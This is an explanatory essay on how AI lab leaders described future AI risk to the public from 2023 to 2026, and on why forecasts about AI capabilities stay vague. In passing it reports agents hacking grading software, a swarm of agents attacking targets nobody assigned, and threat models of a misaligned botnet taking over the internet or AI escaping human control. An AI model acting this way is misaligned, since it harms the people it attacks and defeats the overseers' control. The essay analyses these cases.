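# How AI lab leaders explain future AI risk to the public, and why it is hard to do well

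## What lab leaders have told the public since 2023

Since 2023 the heads of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have publicly warned that those systems could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. They have also promised that the same systems will cure diseases and make the world much richer. They have made these claims in a one-sentence open letter, in essays of up to 19,000 words, in posts on the social network X and before the United Nations Security Council. Their requests have become more specific. In May 2023 they asked the world to take the danger seriously, and by November 2026 they were proposing rules on testing and the speed of development.

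### The terms they use

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The leaders who speak for these labs most often are Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes Claude; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; Elon Musk of xAI; and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent asked to find a security flaw in a website might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches people across most mental work, for example one system that could replace both a tax accountant and a programmer. Speakers define AGI differently, and an Associated Press report, ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), calls the term "loosely defined".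 *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every mental task, and would outdo a leading virologist at virology and a leading general at strategy.

*Recursive self-improvement* happens when AI systems build better AI systems, so that each advance speeds up the next. For example, a model might design and run the experiments used to develop its successor. *Misalignment* is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend, as when an agent taking a test hacks the grading software. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future, such as from an engineered pandemic that kills everyone or a superintelligence that nobody can switch off.

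### One sentence, then long essays

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement to the press. Its signatories wanted "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Altman, Hassabis, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Turing Award is computing's highest prize. Roose, in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), put the number of signatories, who also included Amodei, at more than 350. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed too, but *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the web forum LessWrong, noted that none from Meta did.

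The organisers deliberately kept the text short. They wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might "open up discussion". A sentence that hundreds of people can sign has to leave a lot out, and this one had no date, no account of how extinction would happen and no request beyond the word "priority".

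In October 2024, Amodei published "Machines of Loving Grace", a long essay for general readers about what could go right with AI, from faster medical progress to economic growth in poor countries. Altman published "The Gentle Singularity" on his personal blog in June 2025. A "singularity" here is a point after which machines improve too fast for people to follow. Altman wrote that the climb towards superintelligence had already begun, and that people would experience it as a series of manageable changes.

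In January 2026, Amodei published a 19,000-word companion piece on the dangers, "The Adolescence of Technology". According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, its central claim is that AI that is "better than humans at essentially everything" could be two years away, and that disaster is plausible though not inevitable. Amodei wrote that AI might seize power, autocratic states might use it for repression, or individuals might use it to build biological weapons. He also warned against "doomerism", by which he meant both a belief that doom is certain and a quasi-religious way of talking about the risk. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, guessed that the essay was meant for readers who know the basics, have not thought much about them and will listen because of who is speaking.

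### From warnings to requests for law

The next essay, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was aimed at policymakers. Axios covered it on 10 June 2026 in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. Amodei argued that AI now moves much faster than legislatures can. He based this on scaling laws, the regular pattern by which models gain general ability as companies train them with more computing power. He wrote that another year or two of that pattern would probably produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

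He compared frontier models to aeroplanes and proposed regulating them much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A qualified outside body would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release. Companies would also have to guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and report safety incidents promptly. Other sections covered taxes and jobs, drug approval, civil liberties and the contest with autocracies.

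Amodei wrote that he had not asked for this earlier because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have missed the ones that mattered. Anthropic therefore backed laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results, such as California's SB 53. In his view, the cyber abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview ended the case for waiting. He also responded to colleagues who thought that AI needed "better marketing," writing that people worry because they correctly perceive real risks and that leaders have a duty to stay open about those risks.

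### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Three months later, Amodei (2026) no longer thought testing was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The essay came days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident did little damage, but he feared that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might, within 6 to 12 months, be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled by one operator. He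 estimated the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

He uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders confirm this, not that training halts. He had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argued that current models offer plenty to learn from, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would let researchers greatly reduce the risk.

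He set out three steps. One is for each frontier lab to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside specialists with access like an employee's who check whether the lab keeps its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the evaluators get a desk, a badge, company computers and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic may remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they make the company look bad.

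Labs in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Competitors who meet to do this risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei asked the US government for an exemption. Democracies would then negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps over a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He compared this to the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and thought it was at the very edge of what is possible. He did not want a slowdown to let China overtake the United States. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he backed to prevent this, such as restrictions on advanced chips and better protection against model theft.

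The replies were quick and short. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would also take in embedded evaluators. In a post quoted by ABC7, he wrote that pacing did not mean stopping, but that "it should be slower than it otherwise could be." Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that neither man endorsed the full plan and that Musk named no policy. Hassabis also expressed support, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Zuckerberg instead called on all labs to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve people and customers rather than for recursive self-improvement, according to a post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns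 Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). Wang added that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months.

The two governments that matter most to the plan were unreceptive. Alberto reports that President Donald Trump rejected the proposed slowdown with the remark "whoever wins AI wins", while China's side dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook".

### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September 2026 Altman and Amodei, the chief executives of two of the labs, spoke at a meeting of the UN Security Council. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) notes that France convened the meeting. Bengio and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, also spoke. The Council had first met on the risks of AI in 2023.

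Amodei told the members that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe. Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* lists his requests. He proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He said states would need ways to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments. He also wanted common global standards for testing models and a system for countries to notify one another of serious AI incidents.

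Altman warned more broadly that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and that power could gather in too few hands. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he offered the Council a choice between a "new renaissance" of creativity and an industrial revolution of "upheaval and disarray". The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks* quotes him as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Bengio, who had signed the 2023 statement alongside both men, told the Council that governments should not accept the companies' claim that the labs are trapped in a race, because the race results from the companies' own choices. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

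### November 2026

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, prompted the next round of statements when he announced that he believed he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, with Claude's help. Common Dreams still described the proof as unverified when Wang treated it as a turning point on 22 November. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote on X, in a post that TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes at length. He argued that models now needed specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, rather than more intelligence, to greatly surpass people in every field. He found it hard to imagine that humanity could stay in control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement. On the same day, Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," according to Mint's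 *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*.

Wang asked the industry to take "meaningfully different actions" from its default path. Common Dreams quoted Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, who agreed with the post's main point but complained that it didn't indicate what those actions were or whether Meta would slow down. In a follow-up, Wang conceded that other lab leaders had said much of this before, but wrote that his own point was that the path was not inevitable.

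On 30 November, Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders gave more detail in statements published within hours of each other (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined possible US legislation around five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He again called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He added, in passages quoted in Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that a federal law should leave states free to go further and that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits.

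Amodei also announced steps that Anthropic itself was taking. The company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He said he wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Gangwar reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026) that the company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. An outsider could in principle check these commitments, which was not true of the 2023 sentence. There is still reason for some caution, because the labs may not have kept their earlier promise on evaluators. Zvi judges that the labs, which have trade secrets to protect, have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they announced.

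In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose that the labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before it passed each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest using *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a measure. Constantin pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In an X post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) printed in full, Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter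 a lot.

### Promise and warning in the same text

Except for the one-sentence statement of 2023, these texts usually present AI's benefits along with its dangers. Amodei opened his September essay by saying he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and by describing his father, who died of an illness a few years before doctors could cure it. He mentions the botnet several paragraphs later. Altman told the Security Council that people might lose control of the future, and in the same address he spoke about new medicines and better schools. Altman and Brockman believe AI should leave people more powerful and in control, and they give this as their reason both to keep building it and to set limits. Zvi finds Amodei's habit of opening with the benefits the most frustrating thing about his essays, because Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that all will go well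 if everyone does their job.

By December 2026, a reader who had taken in all of these statements could describe an embedded evaluator, name the four dangers for which Amodei wants tests, and say that Anthropic's next model starts training in January. She would find it much harder to say which jobs that model will finish without help that today's models cannot, how often it will fail at them, or what to look for in September 2027 to judge whether the warning about the botnet had been right. The leaders have published tens of thousands of words on where AI is going, and it is an open question why a careful reader would still not know what the next systems will do.

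## What makes an explanation of future AI vague

A claim about the future is vague when a reader cannot tell what would have to happen for it to come true. Suppose a software company announces that AI will soon do people's tax returns. That could mean that a program will fill in the form of an employee with one job, or that it will handle a business with staff in three countries. The program might succeed nearly every time or half the time, and an accountant might still have to check every line. Six questions bring out what the announcement leaves open, and a reader can put them to any claim about future AI:

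1. Which task will the system do?
2. How reliably will it do it? A program that gets half of all tax returns right helps only someone who can spot the wrong half.
3. Under what conditions? These include the cost, how much a person supervises, and who has access: the public, paying companies or a few people inside the lab.
4. By when?
5. How probable is it? "Could" fits a chance of 1% as well as a chance of 90%.
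6. What observation would show that the claim is false?

The last question depends on the other five. "AI will soon do tax returns" can never be proved wrong, because the company can always reply that "soon" has not come yet. A more specific forecast would give a 70% probability that by April 2028 a program costing under $50 will complete 95 of 100 ordinary returns without an error and without help. In April 2028 anyone could run the program on 100 returns and count how many it got right. The six questions test only whether a forecast can be checked, not whether it will turn out to be right or whether the person making it is sincere.

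### Five statements

Five well-known statements show how much the answers vary. The first is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 extinction statement. The second is OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the AI that worries him a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Wang, in the November post that TheWrap reproduced, wrote of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". The fifth is Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents and a botnet.

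| | Extinction statement | Charter definition of AGI | "Country of geniuses" | "1000x smarter" | Botnet warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which task? | None | "Most economically valuable work", with no list | Several, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult software | "Every field" | Taking over the entire internet and keeping hold of it |
| How reliably? | No answer | Better than humans; no success rate | Better than the most capable humans; no success rate | No answer | No answer |
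| Under what conditions? | No answer | "Highly autonomous"; no cost or access | Alone for up to weeks, through a computer, in millions of copies; no cost | No answer | A swarm more capable than the one in the Hugging Face incident and about as misaligned |
| By when? | No answer | "Uncertain" | Perhaps 1–2 years from January 2026, perhaps much later | No date for this figure | March to September 2027 |
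| How probable? | No answer | No answer | "Decent chance" in 1–2 years, "very strong chance" in the next few | No answer | "Could" |
| What would show it false? | Nothing | Nothing, as it is a definition | No such system after "a few" years | Nothing, as there is no scale | Realistic tests in September 2027 that the best agents clearly fail |

The extinction statement doesn't describe how AI could cause extinction, but it is a call for attention, and its organisers never offered it as a forecast. They hoped to bring extinction risk further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming odd, according to the announcement *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, did describe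 ways AI could cause a disaster, such as by helping someone create bioweapons, in an email to a news outlet. The signatories did not sign that list, so two of them could agree on the statement while disagreeing about every item on the list.

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When somebody predicts AGI for a particular year, this definition is too vague to settle whether the prediction came true. "Most" work could mean most jobs, hours or wages, and "humans" could mean average workers or experts. Nursing and plumbing are economically valuable, so a system that can only use a computer might fall short however clever it is.

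Amodei gives much fuller answers about his "country". He names tasks and says how long the system can work alone, but not how often it would succeed. A footnote in the same essay shows how one could say this. It cites a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. Amodei's probabilities are also hard to interpret. He warns near the start that nothing in the essay is meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood", but a few paragraphs later he gives the two likelihoods in the table.

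Wang's figure is the only multiple among the five, and it is the hardest to interpret. One speed or price can be a thousand times another because both have units, but intelligence has no such unit. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, so someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70. "1000x smarter" might describe a machine that thinks a thousand times faster, one that makes a thousandth as many mistakes, or one that can solve problems no human could solve in any amount of time. Wang used the figure in a remark about how hard it would be to keep control, and did not predict when such a system would exist. He probably meant only "vastly smarter". But the number makes the remark look like a measurement, and both Common Dreams and Mint repeated it.

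Some claims about AI and mathematics from the same month were far easier to check. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* describes an unreleased version of Claude that improved a mathematical bound related to the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two mathematicians examined the result. Most readers will not know the bound, but a specialist can look it up and check whether the improvement is real.

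The botnet warning is the best forecast of these examples. It includes a task, a six-month window, a rough size for the damage and a premise about the agents involved. Its main gap is that it gives no probability. Amodei wrote that his "worry" was that such a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover, so a reader cannot tell whether he thinks the chance is 2% or 60%.

Checking the claim would also take care. Amodei described what a swarm would be able to do, so he would not be proved wrong if no swarm had taken over the internet by September 2027. Evaluators would have to decide what share of machines counts as "the entire internet", then release the best available agents in a large simulated network and count how many machines they seized and held. If the labs slow down because of his warning, the more capable swarm may not exist by then, but that would not mean he had made a mistake. He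 could have avoided this problem by stating separately what he expects if the labs slow down and if they don't.

### How the "country of geniuses" works as a metaphor

A metaphor describes an unfamiliar thing in terms of a familiar one, and the reader carries features of the familiar thing over to the new one. Someone who hears that her computer has a virus can work out that the problem spreads from machine to machine, without knowing any programming. She might also wrongly conclude that the computer will be immune once it recovers. She can't tell from the word "virus" which features apply, so the person who uses the metaphor has to explain. Measuring how much a metaphor changes people's beliefs takes experiments, but a close reading can show which conclusions it invites.

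Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, introduced the "country" in October 2024 as a summary of a definition. He dislikes the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and full of "sci-fi baggage", and prefers "powerful AI". By this he means a model with six properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, such as video, a keyboard and the internet.
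- It can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when necessary.
- It has no body, but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers used to train it can run millions of copies, each of which absorbs information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or work together as people do.

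Amodei repeated this definition in January 2026 and extended the metaphor. He asked readers to imagine that a literal country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, had appeared in about 2027. The reader is the national security adviser who has to assess it.

The metaphor compares AI to a country with roughly the population of Spain, whose people can divide up the work. Some could write software while others ran cyberattacks, designed machines or negotiated with foreign governments. A company could copy the model instead of recruiting and training each worker. This comparison corrects a common picture of AI as one very clever assistant that answers one question at a time, which people may get from using chatbots.

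Comparing AI to a country doesn't convey its speed, so Amodei states the speed separately, and he gives three different figures. In the definition, a copy works at 10 to 100 times human speed. In the thought experiment, AI systems "can operate hundreds of times faster than humans", but in the same sentence the country takes ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. A project that takes a person a year would take about five weeks at 10 times human speed and less than four days at 100 times. The lower figure may allow for time spent waiting for other people and machines, but he doesn't explain this.

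The metaphor also invites at least three conclusions that are wrong or doubtful. The first is that the system's abilities are even. People assume that a genius in physics can count the chairs in a room. According to Outlook India, the International AI Safety Report 2026 notes that current AI systems can solve advanced mathematics problems but still make basic errors in projects with many steps. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that models have different strengths and weaknesses from people, but he argues that they are improving fairly uniformly in every dimension, so the unevenness may not matter in the end. That may be right, but it is a prediction, and a reader who remembers only the word "geniuses" will not know that the metaphor relies on it.

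Readers may also assume that the geniuses have human motives. The people of a country usually want to live, protect their families and be respected, and they disagree with one another. Amodei writes that "the analogy is not perfect" because the geniuses might be completely obedient or have motivations that seem alien to us. Later in the essay, he warns that AI systems could fail in a correlated way because companies train them with similar techniques. Fifty million copies of one model might make the same terrible decision at the same time, which fifty million people are unlikely to do.

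Finally, a country has borders, and its neighbours can watch its army and send an ambassador. An AI model is a file that a company can run in several datacentres and a thief could copy, and its customers are spread across the world. When Amodei discusses terrorism, he has to change the image, first to a genius that anyone can "rent" and then to one in everyone's pocket. A rented assistant poses different dangers from a foreign country and calls for different defences, so the original metaphor does not help much with terrorism.

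Amodei states other limits himself, mostly in the 2024 essay, where he writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and lists five things that would hold back even a country of geniuses. First, cells and animals grow at their own speed, so a cancer cure may take a certain minimum time however clever the researchers are. Second, data can be lacking, as in particle physics, where being smarter would help little until someone builds a bigger accelerator. Third, some systems are too chaotic to predict. Fourth, laws and habits slow down the use of new technology. Fifth, nobody can break the laws of physics. In the 2026 essay he adds that many effects on society may arrive a few years after the technology. Because of this delay, he can expect AI more capable than everyone in one to two years and still allow up to five for it to disrupt half of entry-level office jobs.

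These limits tend to disappear when other people retell the metaphor. Quartz described the AI systems in the 2026 essay as "coordinating flawlessly", whereas Amodei had written that they could work together as humans would. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he strongly believed that "we will face the stark reality" of the country within a year or two. He had written that it could be that close but might also be considerably further away. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (2026) attributed to him the claim that every AI cluster "will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners", but he had asked readers to imagine one such country. The article kept the word "imagine", but many people see only the headline.

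### Four faults that need different repairs

Critics often call a warning "vague" without saying what is wrong with it. A warning can be vague in at least four ways, and fixing one does not fix the others.

An explanation of future AI can be vague because it uses a term without defining it, as most public statements do with "superintelligence." A speaker can fix this by listing tasks that a system must be able to do before the term applies.

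A speaker may use a metaphor without marking it as one. Amodei marks his with the word "imagine" and a warning that the analogy is imperfect. When Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called AI a "creature" in a speech, his listeners had to work out how literally to take him. Wang's remark, quoted by Mint, that the reported Riemann proof came from an "alien mind that we don't understand" is also ambiguous. He might mean that the model reasons in unfamiliar ways, or that it has a mind with wishes of its own. A speaker can fix this ambiguity by saying which features of the metaphor apply to AI and which do not.

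A forecast may lack a date or a probability. The botnet warning gives a date but no probability. This is the easiest fault to fix in the text because it takes only a few words, but the speaker then has to stand by the number.

The fourth fault is a missing step between what a system can do and the harm that follows. Readers who doubt that software can hurt anybody most need this step explained. Wang writes that people could hardly keep control of a system 1,000 times smarter than they are, but he doesn't describe how they would lose it, whether because the system escaped from its datacentre, persuaded its operators to hand over power, or became too useful to switch off.

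Amodei explains how AI could lead to harm in his discussion of biological weapons. He argues that killing many people with a plague takes both the wish to kill and the skill to make the weapon, and that few people have both. Someone with a doctorate in molecular biology usually has a career and a lot to lose. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the wish, and it killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola, but lacked the expertise. A model that guided an untrained person through the work over weeks or months would remove that obstacle. An expert can dispute each part of this argument, for example by asking whether advice can replace laboratory practice. In Amodei's botnet warning, agents attack without instructions and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but he says little about how the attacks would lead to that damage.

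There can be a similar gap between one ability and another. In passages quoted in *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), Wang reasoned from mathematics to everything else. He recalled that OpenAI's model o3 had mastered a hard American mathematics competition in December 2024. He argued that those problems took more intellectual ability than most people need at work, so what the models lacked was practical knowledge. Two years of progress in practical knowledge brought advances in coding and cybersecurity. He concluded that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would put "every field" within reach. Coding offers some support for this pattern, but a program runs in seconds, whereas a drug trial can take years. Wang lists "experimentation" among the remaining gaps but does not estimate how long it would take to close.

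People often try to fix a vague prediction by adding a date. Adding "by 2028" to a prediction of superintelligence makes it sound more precise, but nobody will be able to check it in 2028 if nobody has defined "superintelligence". The long argument over AGI is an example of this problem.

### What AGI means

Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* traces how the goal has changed. It cites the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It also cites a later proposal, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, that a machine should be able to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee.

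Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says the term AGI became popular in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their field had focused too much on single tasks such as chess. They wanted to return to building a broadly capable machine. Robots continued to struggle with physical tasks such as doing laundry and turning doorknobs, and according to Mitchell, common definitions of AGI then stopped including physical tasks. AGI came to mean mastery of mental tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

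OpenAI alone has used several definitions of AGI. Its 2018 charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Our vision for the future of AGI*, on the company's website, describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". That wording was still there in March 2026, according to a copy saved by Longterm Wiki. Altman said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and that he and his interviewer would probably not agree even on the year it arrived. In April 2026 he published new principles for the company that put less weight on AGI than the charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

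Suppose someone forecasts "AGI by the end of 2027", and on 31 December 2027 a system can do almost any office job better than most people but cannot control a robot well enough to make coffee. The forecast is false by Minsky's list and the coffee test, but true or very nearly true by the definition based on what a person can do at a computer. Whether it is true under OpenAI's charter depends on how much of the economy's valuable work is physical and on what "most" means. There may be no date to check on Altman's 2024 view. A forecaster who did not choose a definition in advance can choose one afterwards that makes the forecast true.

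In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to make the term "AGI" less vague with a scale that runs from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". It grades systems on what they can do, regardless of how they work internally. Meredith Ringel Morris, the lead author, called this a practical, empirical definition. ChatGPT already counted as "emerging AGI" on this scale, because it was at least as good as an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. So by one reading, AGI had arrived earlier than most forecasts predicted. The scale is an improvement because it replaces a single threshold with levels. But Scientific American notes that the researchers did not specify which tasks to test, how many a system must do to count as general, or how to measure the human skill it must match.

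Some scientists think the term AGI would be flawed even if it were defined by a list of tasks. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that not even people have general intelligence, because different problems need different abilities and these can conflict. Young children, for example, learn flexibly but plan badly. She calls AGI "a very good marketing slogan". Forecasts can still be useful if she is right, because a claim that a system will do a named job at a stated success rate does not depend on whether intelligence is one thing or many. The lack of an agreed definition is also a practical problem for lawmakers, because the one they choose could decide which systems a law covers. The computer scientist Pei Wang told the magazine that nobody could write a regulation to fit all the definitions of AGI.

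By 2025 many companies had moved on from "AGI" to "superintelligence". *Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas* (Karpf, 2025) calls this "just a rebrand", needed because the promise of AGI had gone stale. That is a little unfair, since the two words usually refer to different levels of ability, but "superintelligence" is also vague. Zuckerberg defines it as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", so AI would fall short of the definition if humans kept a single advantage. Outlook India notes that there is no universally agreed technical threshold. Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived and Wang that it was arriving, but neither named a test that could show which of them was right.

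## The view that future capabilities are hard to describe even for insiders

If this view is right, lab leaders are vague about future AI mostly because the subject is hard to describe, and a more careful speaker would be only slightly clearer. A leader who wants to explain what AI will do in two years has to describe systems that her listeners have never used and that are unlike any person or machine they know. She can't fully explain how those systems work, and there are details she should not reveal.

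### Few people have used the strongest models

In September 2026, Axios illustrated the gap between insiders and the public with two imagined people. A mid-career manager has little time to experiment with AI. She uses it as a search engine and to improve her emails, and she doesn't understand the hype. A data scientist at Anthropic watches models improve all day, then spends nights and weekends discussing whether AI will cure cancer or destroy humankind. Labs work with models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on later models months ahead. Claims about today's AI seem exaggerated to the manager based on her own experience, but she has no experience against which to check claims about next year's AI.

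Surveys and payment records suggest that many people are in the manager's position. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that 49% used chatbots and 24% used them daily, most often to search for information. Few pay for them. Bowley and Wadford (2026), in *Not quite mAInstream*, found AI payments in about 3% of Bank of America's customer households. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* cites a PNC Bank figure of 2% of US households. Parks Associates' *AI Is Moving Beyond Free* found that a far higher share, 22% of consumers in US internet households, reported using a paid version. The banks counted households that pay, whereas Parks Associates asked people what they use, and some of them have access through an employer.

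Even a subscription doesn't always include the strongest model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, people on the free plan and the cheap Go plan get GPT-5.6 Luna, not GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI launched its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, and Notebookcheck reported that subscribers to the $20 Plus plan could use it in two separate tools, Work and Codex, but not in the ordinary chat window. ChatGPT's voice mode can mislead people even more. Willison (2026) pointed out in April that it ran on a much older and weaker model with a knowledge cutoff of April 2024, although people might assume that an AI they can talk to is the smartest one.

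Many people also leave the better models unused. *Reasoning models* work through a problem step by step before they answer. In August 2025 Altman said the share of people using one on a given day had just risen from under 1% to 7% of free users, and from 7% to 24% of Plus subscribers (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that a Plus subscriber at the 95th percentile used 7 times as much reasoning as the median subscriber, and the average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much as that median. The comparison leaves out Codex, where engineers do much of their work, so the real gap is probably wider. OpenAI sells AI and has an interest in telling people that they use too little of it, but the figures fit the others.

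The gap has narrowed a little since then. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announced unlimited text chats with Luna for free users and a button that gives the model more time to think. The gap could widen again. In KBIA's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, would not promise a free version of its eventual successor. That successor will probably be an agent, and it may cost too much to give away.

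Unequal access to new models is a better explanation of why people don't believe the warnings than of why the warnings are vague. Someone who has used an unreleased model can describe it in detail, including which task she gave it, how long it took and where it went wrong. Insiders also see a model only a few weeks before the public does, which doesn't show them what models will do in 2028. A lab leader who talks about 2028 is making a forecast like everyone else, though with better data.

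### Skill at one task does not predict skill at another

Mitchell argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that an AI system's skill at one task is not a good guide to its skill at another, as it often is with people. Large AI systems have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet such systems sometimes fail at elementary problems, or answer a question correctly in one wording and struggle with it in another. Researchers call this unevenness "jagged intelligence". The "country of geniuses" metaphor suggests that AI's abilities are even, because it compares AI to people.

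One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant remarks to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, because the small ones still count. Every model they tested did substantially worse when such remarks were added. Those models are old by now, so the study isn't evidence that a model from late 2026 would make this mistake. But the wider claim doesn't depend on that study. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who thinks that language models do learn about the world, said in late 2025 that they "generalize dramatically worse than people".

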